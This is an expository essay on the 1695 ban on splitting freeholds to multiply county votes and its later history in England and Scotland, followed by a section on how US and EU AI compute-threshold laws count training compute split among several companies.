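The word "receipt" leaves a loophole, however. If a nominee collected the forty shillings and handed them to the landowner the next day, he could say that he was in receipt of the rents. A judge might rule that "actuall" receipt means keeping the money, but the Act does not settle the point.

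The landowner could also comply honestly by letting each man keep the income from his parcel. Each extra vote would then cost him £2 a year, or about £4 per election if contests came every two years. That was sixteen times the five shillings George allegedly received in Breconshire. The landowner could reduce the real cost by choosing men he already supported, such as younger sons or a steward whose wages he could cut. Even so, bribery would usually have been cheaper.

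The rents rule allows a man who keeps his forty shillings to vote as the landowner tells him, whether out of gratitude or fear, or because he rents other land from him. The rule depends on beneficial interest, meaning the right to what the land yields, so an official applying it has no reason to ask who decides how the voter votes. Page's lease in Clitheroe is an example. Page lived in the house, so he had its use, but he had signed away his choice of candidate. This part of section VI would not have affected him, because he was neither a trustee nor a mortgagee.

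### Why the landowner made the deed

The next part of section VI is a purpose test. It voids any conveyance (transfer of property) made "in order to multiply Voices" or to divide an interest in houses or land among several people so that they can vote. Because a void deed has no legal effect, the nominee never became the owner and never had a freehold that entitled him to vote.

This covers the case that the rents rule allows. If a landowner gives ten men their parcels to gain their votes, the deeds are void and he has only his own vote, even if the men really keep the income. If he leaves the same ten parcels to his ten children to provide for them, the deeds are valid and all ten can vote, provided they are men of full age. The landowner's purpose decides whether the deeds are valid, even when the land, its value and the number of votes are the same.

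The official therefore has to establish why somebody signed a deed, which is much harder than finding out who collects a rent. Few landowners would have written the reason down, so he would have to infer it from circumstances. A transfer would look suspicious if it happened just before an election, if nobody paid for it, or if the parties soon reversed it, as with the deed to Dean in Clitheroe.

The Act does not specify whether giving someone a vote has to be the main purpose of dividing the land. For example, a father might divide his land partly to provide for his sons and partly to give them votes. The Act also does not specify whose purpose counts if the landowner wants votes and the buyer only wants a field.

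### One vote for one house

Section VI ends by allowing "noe more than one single Voice" for the same house or tenement. To apply this rule, the official needed to know only whether two people were claiming a vote for one property, not their income or motive. The poll clerks recorded the place of each freehold, so he could begin by looking for repeated entries. But if an entry gave only the name of a village, he could not tell from it whether two men meant the same house.

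It is hard to decide what counts as one property. A house is usually easy to recognise, but lawyers used "tenement" for almost any holding of land. If the £20 estate is a single tenement, it carries one vote however many deeds the owner signs. If each of the ten parcels becomes a separate tenement when he divides the estate, the one-house rule permits all ten votes. The Act has no test for choosing between these readings. An estate of ten separate cottages, each worth forty shillings a year, would carry ten votes on either reading.

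The rule also affects people who never meant to create votes. If two brothers inherit a house worth £10 a year, each has £5, well above the qualification, but only one can vote, and the Act does not specify which. For a similar problem in Clitheroe, local custom barred a tenant from voting if the owner of the inheritance voted.

The table gives the number of votes each rule would allow if it were the only one. It assumes that the landowner has no other freehold, that everyone who holds a share is otherwise qualified to vote, and that each parcel counts as a separate tenement.

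| What happens to the £20 estate | Rents rule | Purpose test | One-house rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nominees hold parcels on trust, and the landowner keeps the rents | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten men receive parcels and keep the rents, but the landowner's aim is to gain votes | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten sons inherit one parcel each, for family reasons | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten sons inherit equal shares in a single house worth £20 a year | 10 | 10 | 1 |

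Since all three rules applied at once, the lowest number in each row is the number of votes allowed. Only the ten sons with separate parcels get ten votes. The result in the second row depends on the purpose test, which is the hardest of the three rules to apply.

### What the sheriff could ask at the poll

The Act gave sheriffs little help in applying these rules. If a candidate demanded it, a voter had to swear that he was a freeholder of the county, that his land was worth forty shillings a year and lay in a named place, and that he had not already voted. The oath did not cover trusts, the reason for the deed, other claims on the same house or who received the rents. Under the 1429 statute, a sheriff could ask a man how much he could spend, and a nominee who passed his rents to the landowner would have had to lie or admit that the forty shillings were not his. The same nominee could take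 the 1695 oath with a fairly clear conscience if he believed that his deed was valid.

A voter who knowingly swore falsely risked the penalties for perjury, and so did anyone who persuaded him to. Sheriffs and other officers who wilfully broke the Act owed £500 to each person they had wronged. Section VI contains no fine for the landowner or his nominees. If his scheme failed the purpose test, the landowner lost the extra votes but, on the wording of the Act, still owned the land.

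## How the prohibition worked in practice until its repeal

Some landowners went on creating votes after section VI became law. A common method in the eighteenth century was to convey a freehold to a nominee just before an election and take it back as soon as he had voted. By 1712 Parliament was legislating on the subject again. The preamble to the Elections (Fraudulent Conveyances) Act 1711 repeats the ban in section VI and states that "notwithstanding this provision to the contrary", people had lately used "many fraudulent and scandalous practices" to multiply votes in county elections.

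The preamble gives no figures, and lawmakers have an interest in making an abuse sound serious. Still, Parliament probably would not have passed a second Act if the first had stopped the practice.

### How the 1711 Act made sham transfers binding

The new Act became law in May 1712 and left section VI in force. A temporary conveyance depended on an agreement to undo it, such as a trust, a bond or a clause in the deed. The Act voided such agreements if the parties had made the deed fraudulently to create a vote. It treated the deed as "free and absolute" against the person who had signed it, so the nominee could keep the land.

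The Act also set a penalty of £40 for each sham deed and each vote cast using one. The landowner owed it for signing the deed, the nominee for voting, and anyone else for drawing up the deed knowing its purpose. The money went to whoever sued for it, along with full legal costs.

Under the 1711 Act, a landowner with £20 a year who signed nine temporary deeds for parcels worth £2 a year each could lose the parcels as well as the votes. If land sold for twenty times its yearly income, the parcels would be worth £360. He would owe another £360 in penalties for the nine deeds.

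The Act penalised a nominee for voting but not for accepting the deed. On paper, this gave every nominee a good reason to betray the landowner, because he could take his parcel, stay away from the poll, keep land worth £40 and sue the landowner for £40 more.

A landowner could choose men who had more to lose than £40, such as a steward who might lose his job or a farmer who rented most of his land from the same owner and might lose his farm. Somebody also had to prove that the parties had made the deed to create a vote and had agreed to reverse it. The remedy did not affect a landowner who gave the parcels away for good, since those deeds already bound him.

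### A year's wait, a tax record and a new oath

The rest of the Act relied less on proving anyone's purpose. From 1 May 1712, a county voter had to have received the rents of his freehold, or been entitled to them, for a year before the election. The rents had to be worth at least forty shillings and be for "his own use", a phrase that closed the loophole left by the word "receipt" in section VI.

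A man who had acquired his land by inheritance, marriage, a will or appointment to an office did not have to wait. People seldom acquire land in these ways just to win an election, so the exceptions served partly as a purpose test. But an official could check them against a will or a marriage settlement without asking why anyone had signed a deed.

The year's wait made it much harder to create votes once an election was expected. A landowner could still keep permanent nominees, but each parcel then had to stay in the nominee's name for at least a year, and the nominee was legally entitled to the rents.

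The Act also required the voter's land to have paid public taxes, church rates and parish duties in the same proportion as other forty-shilling holdings nearby. Some property, such as tithes and lawyers' chambers in the inns of court, did not usually pay all these charges, so people with real holdings began almost at once to doubt whether they could vote. Parliament passed another Act in 1713 to protect them, explaining that it had meant the tax payments only as a measure of the land's value.

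A new oath replaced the one from 1695. The voter now had to swear that nobody had granted him his freehold "fraudulently on purpose to qualify [him] to give [his] vote". Any other voter could demand the oath, whereas previously only a candidate could. The clerks recorded who had sworn it, and the sheriff had to deposit the poll books with the county records within twenty days, so anyone suing for penalties had a list to start from.

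Parliament extended these rules to other kinds of vote over much of the eighteenth century. In 1740 it legislated against fraudulent freeholds in cities that counted as counties, and in 1763 against votes based on annuities and rent-charges, which are rights to a yearly payment from someone else's land.

Some boroughs gave the vote to freemen, who were members of the town corporation. A corporation could admit as many freemen as it needed. The *Freeman (Admission) Act 1763* made new freemen wait twelve months before voting, unless they had become freemen by birth, marriage or apprenticeship. The penalty was £100 for a freeman who voted too soon and £500 for an official who backdated an admission.

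These Acts are indirect evidence of how well the earlier ones worked. They show that people were still creating votes, but that some had turned to annuities and corporation memberships, perhaps because temporary freeholds had become riskier. No surviving count of nominee voters in England shows how far the total fell.

### Scotland's "nominal and fictitious" votes

The evidence from Scotland is better. Scotland kept its own county franchise after its union with England in 1707, and that franchise made votes easier to manufacture. A voter had to hold land directly from the Crown, and the land had to be officially valued at £400 Scots a year (about £33 sterling), or at forty shillings on an older valuation. He needed only the superiority, the feudal position directly beneath the Crown, and did not have to farm the land or collect its full rent. A landowner could separate the superiority from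 the land itself.

Adam explains in *View of the Political State of Scotland in the Last Century* how landowners created extra votes. The landowner granted the land to a friend, who became his feudal tenant. The landowner then surrendered the superiority, his position as the friend's feudal lord, to the Crown and received a new charter, which allowed him to give the superiority to the intended voter for life. Finally, the friend gave the land back, leaving the voter with a nearly worthless title that carried a vote.

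The number of votes a landowner could make depended on the official valuation of his land. The Spectator, a weekly magazine, calculated that a man with land valued at £4,000 Scots could make ten votes without risk, because he could put a clause in the deed returning the freehold to him after the election. Landowners also combined small holdings to make votes. In an 1818 contest between the Hamilton and Douglas families, they bought pieces of superiority worth as little as £10 Scots and put enough of them together to make one voter.

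Parliament first responded in 1713 with an oath against secret trusts, which it replaced with a longer one in 1734. The voter had to swear that the estate was really his, that he had made no hidden promise to return it, and that his title was not "nominal or fictitious". According to Adam, landowners stopped using trusts and began giving away bare superiorities instead. A man who held a superiority for life really did own it, even if it brought him almost nothing, and such men soon decided they could safely swear the oath.

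Shortly before the general election of 1768, the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, tried to check whether voters were taking the oath truthfully. It ordered suspected fictitious voters to answer detailed questions about who had paid for their titles and whether they felt bound to return them, and it struck off those who refused. The House of Lords reversed these decisions on appeal. People concluded that the oath was the only permitted test, and the number of fictitious voters grew almost unchecked until 1784. After that year's election, prosecutors tried several Moray voters for swearing falsely but won no convictions.

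A list that the Whig opposition compiled in 1788 to help manage its Scottish interests shows the result. Scotland had 2,662 county voters, 178 of them in Aberdeenshire. The compiler listed 44 of the Aberdeenshire voters under the Duke of Gordon and 33 under the Earl of Fife, including Fife himself. Together they made up 43 per cent of the county's voters. The compiler doubted that five of these 77 men would take the oath. The oath evidently troubled some of them, but far too few to break either landowner's influence.

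The Court of Session's *Henry Lindsay v William Drysdale* (1788) shows how much a nominal voter could admit and still win. Lindsay's elder brother had given him a superiority in Fife worth 2s. 6d. a year. Lindsay admitted that he had paid nothing for it, that his brother had covered the legal costs, and that the gift's only purpose was to give him a vote. But he denied any obligation to return it or to vote as his brother wished, and offered to repeat this on oath. Most of the judges found no hidden trust and ordered the county's voters to admit him.

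The Scottish approach was close to the opposite of section VI. The judges asked whether the title was really Lindsay's, and once they were satisfied that it was, they did not disqualify him because of the motive for creating it. If a court had applied the English purpose test to his admissions, the deed would have been void.

The House of Lords changed course in 1790, when it ordered Sir John Macpherson, one of the Duke of Gordon's voters, to answer questions about his title. Within months the Court of Session had struck off other Aberdeenshire voters who refused to answer or gave unsatisfactory answers. Direct questioning removed people whom the oath had let through. Adam considered the decisions fatal to the nominal votes of the time, though landowners later revived the practice in modified forms.

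A statute of 1743 also limited challenges to the first four months after a man joined the roll. In *Alexander Milne v Freeholders of Aberdeenshire* (1791), the objectors argued that four months was enough to read a title deed but not to discover a secret arrangement. The Court of Session agreed, but its decision was overturned on appeal. After that, a nominal voter who escaped notice for four months was fairly safe unless his circumstances changed.

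One effective check came from outside election law. When the Duke of Montrose's son divided a superiority into fourteen parts to make fourteen voters, the man who held the land beneath it, Sir James Colquhoun, objected to having fourteen superiors. He won in 1781, and again on appeal in 1782. The law already gave Colquhoun a right to refuse the division, so he did not have to prove why anyone had made it.

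### Paper sales after 1832

After the Reform Act for Scotland of 1832, a bare superiority no longer qualified anyone new to vote, though existing voters kept their votes for life. New county voters needed property worth £10 a year, and a lifetime interest in it was enough. Political agents soon found ways to create such interests on paper.

According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Edward Horsman described the most common way to split property for votes to the House of Commons in February 1837. The owner of premises worth £100 a year nominally sells ten men a life interest of £10 a year each. The price is £200 a man, which none of them has, so each signs a promise to pay it and owes 5 per cent interest, or £10 a year. The owner then rents the premises back for £10 a year from each man. The rent and interest cancel out, so no money has to change hands. The owner continues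 to occupy the premises, and the county gains ten voters.

Horsman had figures for six counties near Edinburgh. The table gives three for which he provided comparable totals.

| County | Voters in 1832 | Voters by early 1837 | Non-resident voters in 1832 | Non-resident voters by early 1837 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haddington | 513 | 714 | 27 | 151 |
| Peebles | 301 | 576 | 15 | 218 |
| Selkirk | 180 | 562 | 0 | 288 |

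Non-residents made up about three-quarters of the increase in voters in Peebles and Selkirk. Some would have genuinely bought property, so the figures do not measure fictitious votes directly. Horsman was also a partisan, who accused the Tories of starting the practice and said his own side had followed reluctantly, in self-defence. But he admitted that both parties were doing it, and such a sudden increase in voters who lived elsewhere is hard to explain without organised vote-making.

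The officials who kept the register could not reliably exclude fictitious votes. The Spectator's *Scotland* reported in September 1838 that a sheriff had refused a Midlothian man's vote because he had no real beneficial interest in the property. The appeal court overruled the sheriff, and local Tories complained that nearly two hundred fictitious Whig votes would now go on the register.

The practice continued a generation later. In an 1869 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Motion for a Return*, the Liberal member Craufurd claimed that a Conservative had won Peebles by 361 votes to 358 with the help of about fifty fictitious votes. A correspondent had told him that about 110 of Bute's 1,073 voters were fictitious, and that at most fifteen of those lived there. Eight men, including a naval captain in London and a lawyer in Edinburgh, qualified through the same house in Rothesay.

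Craufurd also had a copy of the property register for Peebles. It showed thirty-four new owners or life-renters of house property in the town, some with only half a floor. A voter had to possess his property for six months before 31 July, and all thirty-four deeds were dated 28, 29 or 30 January, just early enough to qualify. The waiting period had stopped nobody who planned ahead, and the agents could do the work every January without knowing when the next election would be.

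Agents had some difficulty finding nominees. John Hope, an Edinburgh lawyer who had placed thirty voters on two farms, told a parliamentary committee that he had spent nearly two months in 1837 looking for seventeen willing men. The next year he wanted two more, found one, and used his own name for the other. This difficulty may have limited paper votes at least as much as the oath did.

### Buying a freehold only for the vote

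In England, the Reform Act of 1832 kept the forty-shilling qualification for freeholds that a voter owned outright. A man who held a freehold only for life now generally needed one worth £10 a year, unless he occupied the property or had acquired it through means such as marriage, a will or appointment to an office. This made the cheap life grant, which candidates in Breconshire had accepted in the 1690s, much less useful for creating votes. The Act also introduced an annual register of voters, which a man could join only after holding his freehold for six months.

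The register gave lawyers a regular occasion to argue about section VI. Officials called revising barristers heard objections to names on the register, and from 1843 the losing side could appeal to the Court of Common Pleas on a point of law. One question was whether the phrase "in order to multiply Voices" covered a man who had paid the full price for land but wanted it only for the vote.

In Alexander v Newman (1846), the court upheld votes created by splitting land, ruling that a genuine sale was not void just because the parties hoped to create voters by it.

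Read literally, section VI supports the opposite result, because it covers conveyances made to multiply votes and makes no exception for buyers who pay. The 1711 Act gives some support to the court's narrower reading, since it dealt with deeds made "in any fraudulent or collusive manner", and a real sale is neither. A practical argument also supports the narrower reading. A strict one would have threatened an honest buyer's title to land he had paid for, merely because he valued the vote that the law had attached to it.

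Under the narrower reading, section VI prevented far less than its words suggested. An objector who proved that a deed was meant to create a vote also had to show that the sale was a pretence.

The Anti-Corn Law League, which campaigned against import duties on grain, was already relying on real sales. In the mid-1840s it urged its supporters to buy freeholds in counties where landowners usually controlled the seats. A freehold that yielded forty shillings a year cost £40 at twenty times its yearly income, so a thousand new League voters would have to spend £40,000 in total, before legal fees. A landowner who divided land among a thousand obedient nominees would pay little more than the fees, if they returned the land afterwards.

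The freehold land societies made such purchases easier for people with modest wages. James Taylor founded the first in Birmingham in 1847. Members paid in small instalments, and the society bought a large piece of land and divided it among them. For example, a society could spend £4,000 on an estate worth £200 a year and split it into a hundred plots at £40 each. Each plot would qualify its owner to vote if it really yielded forty shillings a year.

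Section VI describes almost exactly this practice of dividing an estate among many people to enable them to vote. But these buyers kept their land and any income from it, and neither the League nor a society could take the land back from a member who voted for the other side. The schemes spread ownership along with the votes, so there was no reason to forbid them under a rule against deception, though there was under a rule against deliberately multiplying votes.

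The League also used the registration system against its opponents. In Hansard, Charles Newdegate, a member for North Warwickshire, complained that people connected with the League had objected to large numbers of genuine voters there. He said they had a poor labourer sign the notices and targeted voters who lived far away, for whom coming to court would be most expensive. The procedure was meant to remove false voters, but genuine voters could also be removed if they decided that keeping the vote was not worth the journey.

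### Why the practice died out

The secret ballot of 1872 stopped landowners from checking how their nominees had voted. This mattered less than it might have fifty years earlier, because the Edinburgh agents whom Horsman described had picked reliable party men who would vote for the party without supervision, rather than relying on frightened tenants. Gladstone was still denouncing fictitious votes when he campaigned in Midlothian in 1879.

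Parliament had more success when it limited the number of votes that one property could carry. The Reform Act of 1867 restricted votes from shared property, and the Representation of the People Act 1884 went further, allowing only one of several men who owned a property together to register to vote as its owner. The 1884 Act exempted men who had acquired their shares by inheritance, marriage or will, and business partners who worked on the premises. It also ended nearly all new votes based on rent-charges.

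Ten sons who inherited the single house worth £20 a year in equal shares could all vote under the 1884 rule, although the one-house rule of 1695 allowed them one vote between them. Ten party workers who bought the same house together would have one vote. An official could apply the 1884 rule by finding out how the owners had got their shares, without asking what they had hoped to achieve. The Peebles agents could no longer create new voters by putting several owners into one house, but men already on the register kept their votes, and the rule did not prevent anyone from buying a separate plot of his own.

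The 1884 Act also gave the vote to working-class householders in the counties, and the British and Irish electorate grew from about three million to more than five million. This growth probably weakened vote-making as much as the ban did. Craufurd had pointed out that the method was practical only in small counties. In the Peebles election he described, which was decided by three votes, fifty fictitious votes were about 7 per cent of those cast. In a contest with 10,000 votes, they would be 0.5 per cent. One agent had needed two months to find just seventeen willing men, so an agent could no longer expect to change many results this way.

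Both changes came in the same year, so the evidence does not separate their effects. The specific rule meant that agents could not keep adding owners to one house, and the larger electorate would have given them less reason to, even in cases the rule still allowed.

In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 on the basis of residence, and to many women over 30. Landowners then had little reason to create voters by granting freeholds, because nearly all men could already vote where they lived. Someone with business premises in another constituency could still cast a second vote there, but nobody could vote more than twice at a general election.

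Parliament repealed most of the 1711 Act in 1867 as part of a general clearance of old statutes. The part that made sham transfers binding lasted until 1918, when the new franchise law repealed it. Section VI of the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695* remained in force until the Representation of the People Act 1948 repealed it, according to the official text of the 1695 Act. The 1948 Act also abolished the extra vote for business premises.

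## Counting by the model or the cluster, whoever owns it

A regulator could start by adding up all the compute used for one model, whoever owns the machines, and comparing the total with the threshold. For companies A, B and C the total is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The one-house rule of 1695 worked in much the same way, since it gave a house one vote however many people had a share in it. Most compute laws count this way, but they also have to assign someone the duty to report, and in some of them it then matters again who did which part.

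### California and New York

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and suited to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, does not mention owners in this definition. The operation count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model.

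If A, B and C train at the same time, there is one run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the model is clearly a frontier model. It is slightly less clear if they take turns. C's lawyer might add A's original run to the changes that C made and leave out B's, because B is not "the developer" who is asking. That gives

5 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 10^26 FLOP,

which is not more than 10^26. The argument would probably fail. The Act lists what the total must include without limiting it to those items, and the underlying question is how much computing power trained the model.

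The bigger difficulty is who has to report. The Act's duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Those words would probably cover all three companies, but the person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to reach the threshold. A, B and C each used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never intended to use more, so the Act, read literally, covers none of them, even though it covers the model they made.

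A court could avoid this result in some cases. A developer that rents all its chips still uses their computing power, so a person can "use" machines that belong to someone else. If A planned the run and hired B and C to do two-thirds of it, A arguably used all 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is harder to argue if the three are equal partners. The Act includes affiliates when it measures a developer's revenue, but it has no such wording for compute.

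The condition is probably deliberate. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a graduate student fine-tunes them on a few thousand medical questions. Her model is also a frontier model, because its total compute includes the original run. She is exempt from the Act's duties only because she did not use 10^26 FLOP herself. Any new wording that covers A, B and C needs another way to exclude her.

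California's Department of Technology could suggest one, because it must recommend updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Counting each company's own compute is simple, because each company knows how much it has used. But outsiders would struggle to verify the count, because estimating the total from the finished model doesn't show how three companies shared the work.

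New York has the same problem, because the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier developer in the same words. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. So moving B and C to Texas would not take the model outside the Act if A did its third in New York.

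### Cumulative compute in the EU

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to make synthetic training data, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests and for experiments that only informed its staff.

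A developer can estimate its total from the 6ND formula or from its hardware records:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not the number of parameters, as in 6ND), L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical top speed and U is the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example for an NVIDIA H100 chip uses a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and assumes that U is 50 per cent. On those figures, A would need about 11,700 chips for 100 days to do its share. The hardware formula suits a divided run because each company can apply it to its own machines, and somebody can then add the three results. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent.

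A, B and C each exceed the European threshold alone, so a better test is the version in which sixteen companies each perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, as long as the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does the later work. If the sixteen companies all work for one provider, their number makes no difference.

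The duties fall on the provider, defined as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They can apply even if no single organisation performed 10^25 FLOP itself. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then releases it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case.

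This handles a split better than California's approach does, because someone has to supply any model that reaches customers. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But a consortium that used its model only for private research would probably have no duties. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

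The Commission has a separate rule for an outsider who modifies someone else's model. As a rough criterion, the outsider becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This protects the graduate student, but it also creates a gap for a long line of contributors. Suppose that the sixteen companies are strangers, and that each publishes its version for the next one to find. Company number k then adds

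1 ÷ (k − 1)

of the compute already in the model. The second company adds 100 per cent and the third adds 50 per cent, so both become providers. The fourth adds exactly a third, which is not more than a third, and everyone after it adds less. The model grows from 2.8 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP without acquiring a new provider.

Sixteen companies following a common plan could hardly use this gap, since the Commission could treat them as a consortium or as acting on one another's behalf. The Commission could also depart from the criterion, which is only indicative. But the gap shows that a rule for small changes needs to count successive changes together.

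### Clusters and the cables between them

Of the American texts, Executive Order 14110 dealt best with a divided model. It covered models and clusters separately. Companies had to report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (Federal Register, 2023). This applied even if a company had not used that much compute itself, so A, B and C would probably all have had to report.

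It dealt less well with divided hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were networked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP per second.

A run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP does not need such a cluster if the developer can wait 100 days. Chips that achieve 40 per cent of their top speed would need a combined top speed of only about 4.3 × 10^19. So suppose that the developer wants to finish in 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. It then needs

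1.5 × 10^26 ÷ (2.6 × 10^6 × 0.4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP per second,

which is over the line.

Dividing the ownership alone would not change this. If A, B and C each bought a third of the racks in one building and left the cables as they were, the machines would still form one cluster with a top speed of 1.4 × 10^20, though each company could deny possessing all of it. If each company put its machines in its own building, there would be three clusters, each with a top speed of about 4.8 × 10^19, and none would qualify for reporting, even if a single company owned all three buildings. The location rule so gave developers a reason to spread their chips out, whoever owned them.

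In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), which dropped the condition about a single data centre and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Three buildings with faster links between them would have been one cluster. The companies could have answered by using slightly slower links. With the low-communication training that Douillard's team developed, this would have cost them little. One full exchange of a trillion 32-bit numbers at 300 gigabits per second takes

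2 × 10^12 × 32 ÷ (3 × 10^11) ≈ 213 seconds.

If a 30-day run has 235,000 steps, as DeepSeek-V3's did, and the companies exchange data every 500 steps, the 470 exchanges add about 28 hours. This assumes that the method works as well with a trillion weights as it did in much smaller tests. Since training can now tolerate slower connections, a fixed minimum network speed is a weak way to decide which machines to count as one cluster.

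The proposed rule was also weaker than the order in how it covered models. It applied to anyone "conducting any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. If A, B and C trained at the same time, they would all be conducting one large run, but if they took turns, each could call its turn a separate run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Department defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but the rule did not add successive runs together. However, its definition of a company included "any other organized group of persons", so the Department might have been able to treat three firms with a joint plan as one.

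Nobody tested these readings. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the order behind it ended two months later. The table applies each text to A, B and C, assuming they finish in 30 days on three separate sites.

| Text | What it counts | Over the threshold? | Who has to report |
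|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the model | Yes | Possibly nobody, unless one person used the whole amount |
| EU AI Act | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the model | Yes | Whoever places the model on the EU market |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the model | Yes | Each company developing it |
| 2024 proposed rule, training runs | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for one shared run, or 5 × 10^25 for each turn | Only if the turns count as one run | Each company conducting the run |
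| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second at each site | No | Nobody |
| 2024 proposed rule, clusters | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP per second if the links exceed 300 gigabits per second | Only with fast links | Unclear, since each company possesses a third |

### When several runs make one model

Counting by the model works only if people agree on what one model is. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for techniques that produce a capable model without exceeding a threshold. They wrote around the end of 2024, when the executive order was in force and California had just vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53.

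A definition can easily miss successive runs. Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047 as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. A's model would have been below that, so B's and C's training would have added nothing to the legal total, and the finished model would not have been covered. SB 53 fixed this by counting modifications from the beginning.

For the executive order, which did not mention fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derived the figure from published experiments in which a model's loss, its error in predicting text, fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15). Repeated measurements of the loss varied by about 1 per cent, so they looked for an improvement of 2 per cent, large enough not to be chance. The compute needed for that is

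0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they rounded up.

This calculation finds the smallest improvement that a researcher could reliably measure, not the smallest one that matters for safety. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite work in which fine-tuning with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute greatly improved performance on some tasks. But their proposal, unlike the Commission's one-third criterion, adds up all the fine-tuning, so a developer can't escape it by doing 10 per cent at a time.

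Merging is easier to deal with. A, B and C could each train a copy of the model on different data and average the weights at the end. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to count the compute behind all the weights that it merges, averages or uses as a starting point. Low-communication training is a series of such averages, so the rule covers it almost as written. The rule also covers companies that train parts of a model separately with hardly any traffic between them, which Seferis and Fist's method can't detect. The compute for every part would clearly count toward the legal total, though a regulator might never notice the separate training.

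Distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the answers of an existing "teacher", is a harder case. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models in one set of experiments matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, and that a student can be up to about ten times smaller than its teacher. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless they are public, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. New York's original Act went further. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, as a law firm's note on JD Supra explains. The March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

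Distillation is less useful for companies that want to divide a run than these savings suggest. Suppose that A, B and C each train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a fourth company trains a student on all their answers. None of the teachers learned what a model of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would have learned, so the student would probably be closer to a very good model of their own size. The more serious case is when a developer never releases a teacher above the threshold, but the public gets a student below the threshold. SB 53 partly covers this case. Training the teacher makes a company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer has to assess the risks of using the teacher internally, but the student can still reach the public without a transparency report.

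Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. One is to cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold. This follows from counting by the model and would need only good records. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for any model that reuses another, to match the largest compute savings. This seems too blunt, because most students save much less, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings.

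They also discuss model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. Spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute, though this makes the model expensive to use. Both techniques weaken the threshold by reducing the compute needed or moving it from training to answering, and a single owner can use them as easily as three. If B expands A's model, the law can add their compute together, as the EU's cumulative total already seems to require.

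### Keeping accounts for a whole project

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count everything a developer spends on a model project, not just what went into the finished weights. This includes discarded versions and any teacher model the developer trains. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had partly learned.

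Their definition also covers split ownership, since a single developer can consist of several legal entities "in formal partnership". If A, B and C had a contract to build the model together, they would be one developer and their shares would be counted together. This closes the gap in California's definition without affecting the graduate student, who has no contract with the company whose weights she downloaded.

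The student also benefits from a separate exemption. Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind other people's free, openly available models and data. They argue that it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and that using one gives nobody a special advantage because anyone can have it.

This exemption could become the new way to split a run. A could publish its unfinished weights, and B could download them and count only its own work. Casper and colleagues foresaw this and suggest that a developer should still count anything it has released itself within, say, the previous six months. Because partners are one developer, B would have to count A's release. A developer could get round the time limit by waiting, but three turns of 100 days with two pauses of six months would take about 22 months, longer than the 18 months that Seferis and Fist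 think a developer would accept. Publishing the weights would also give the unfinished model to every competitor.

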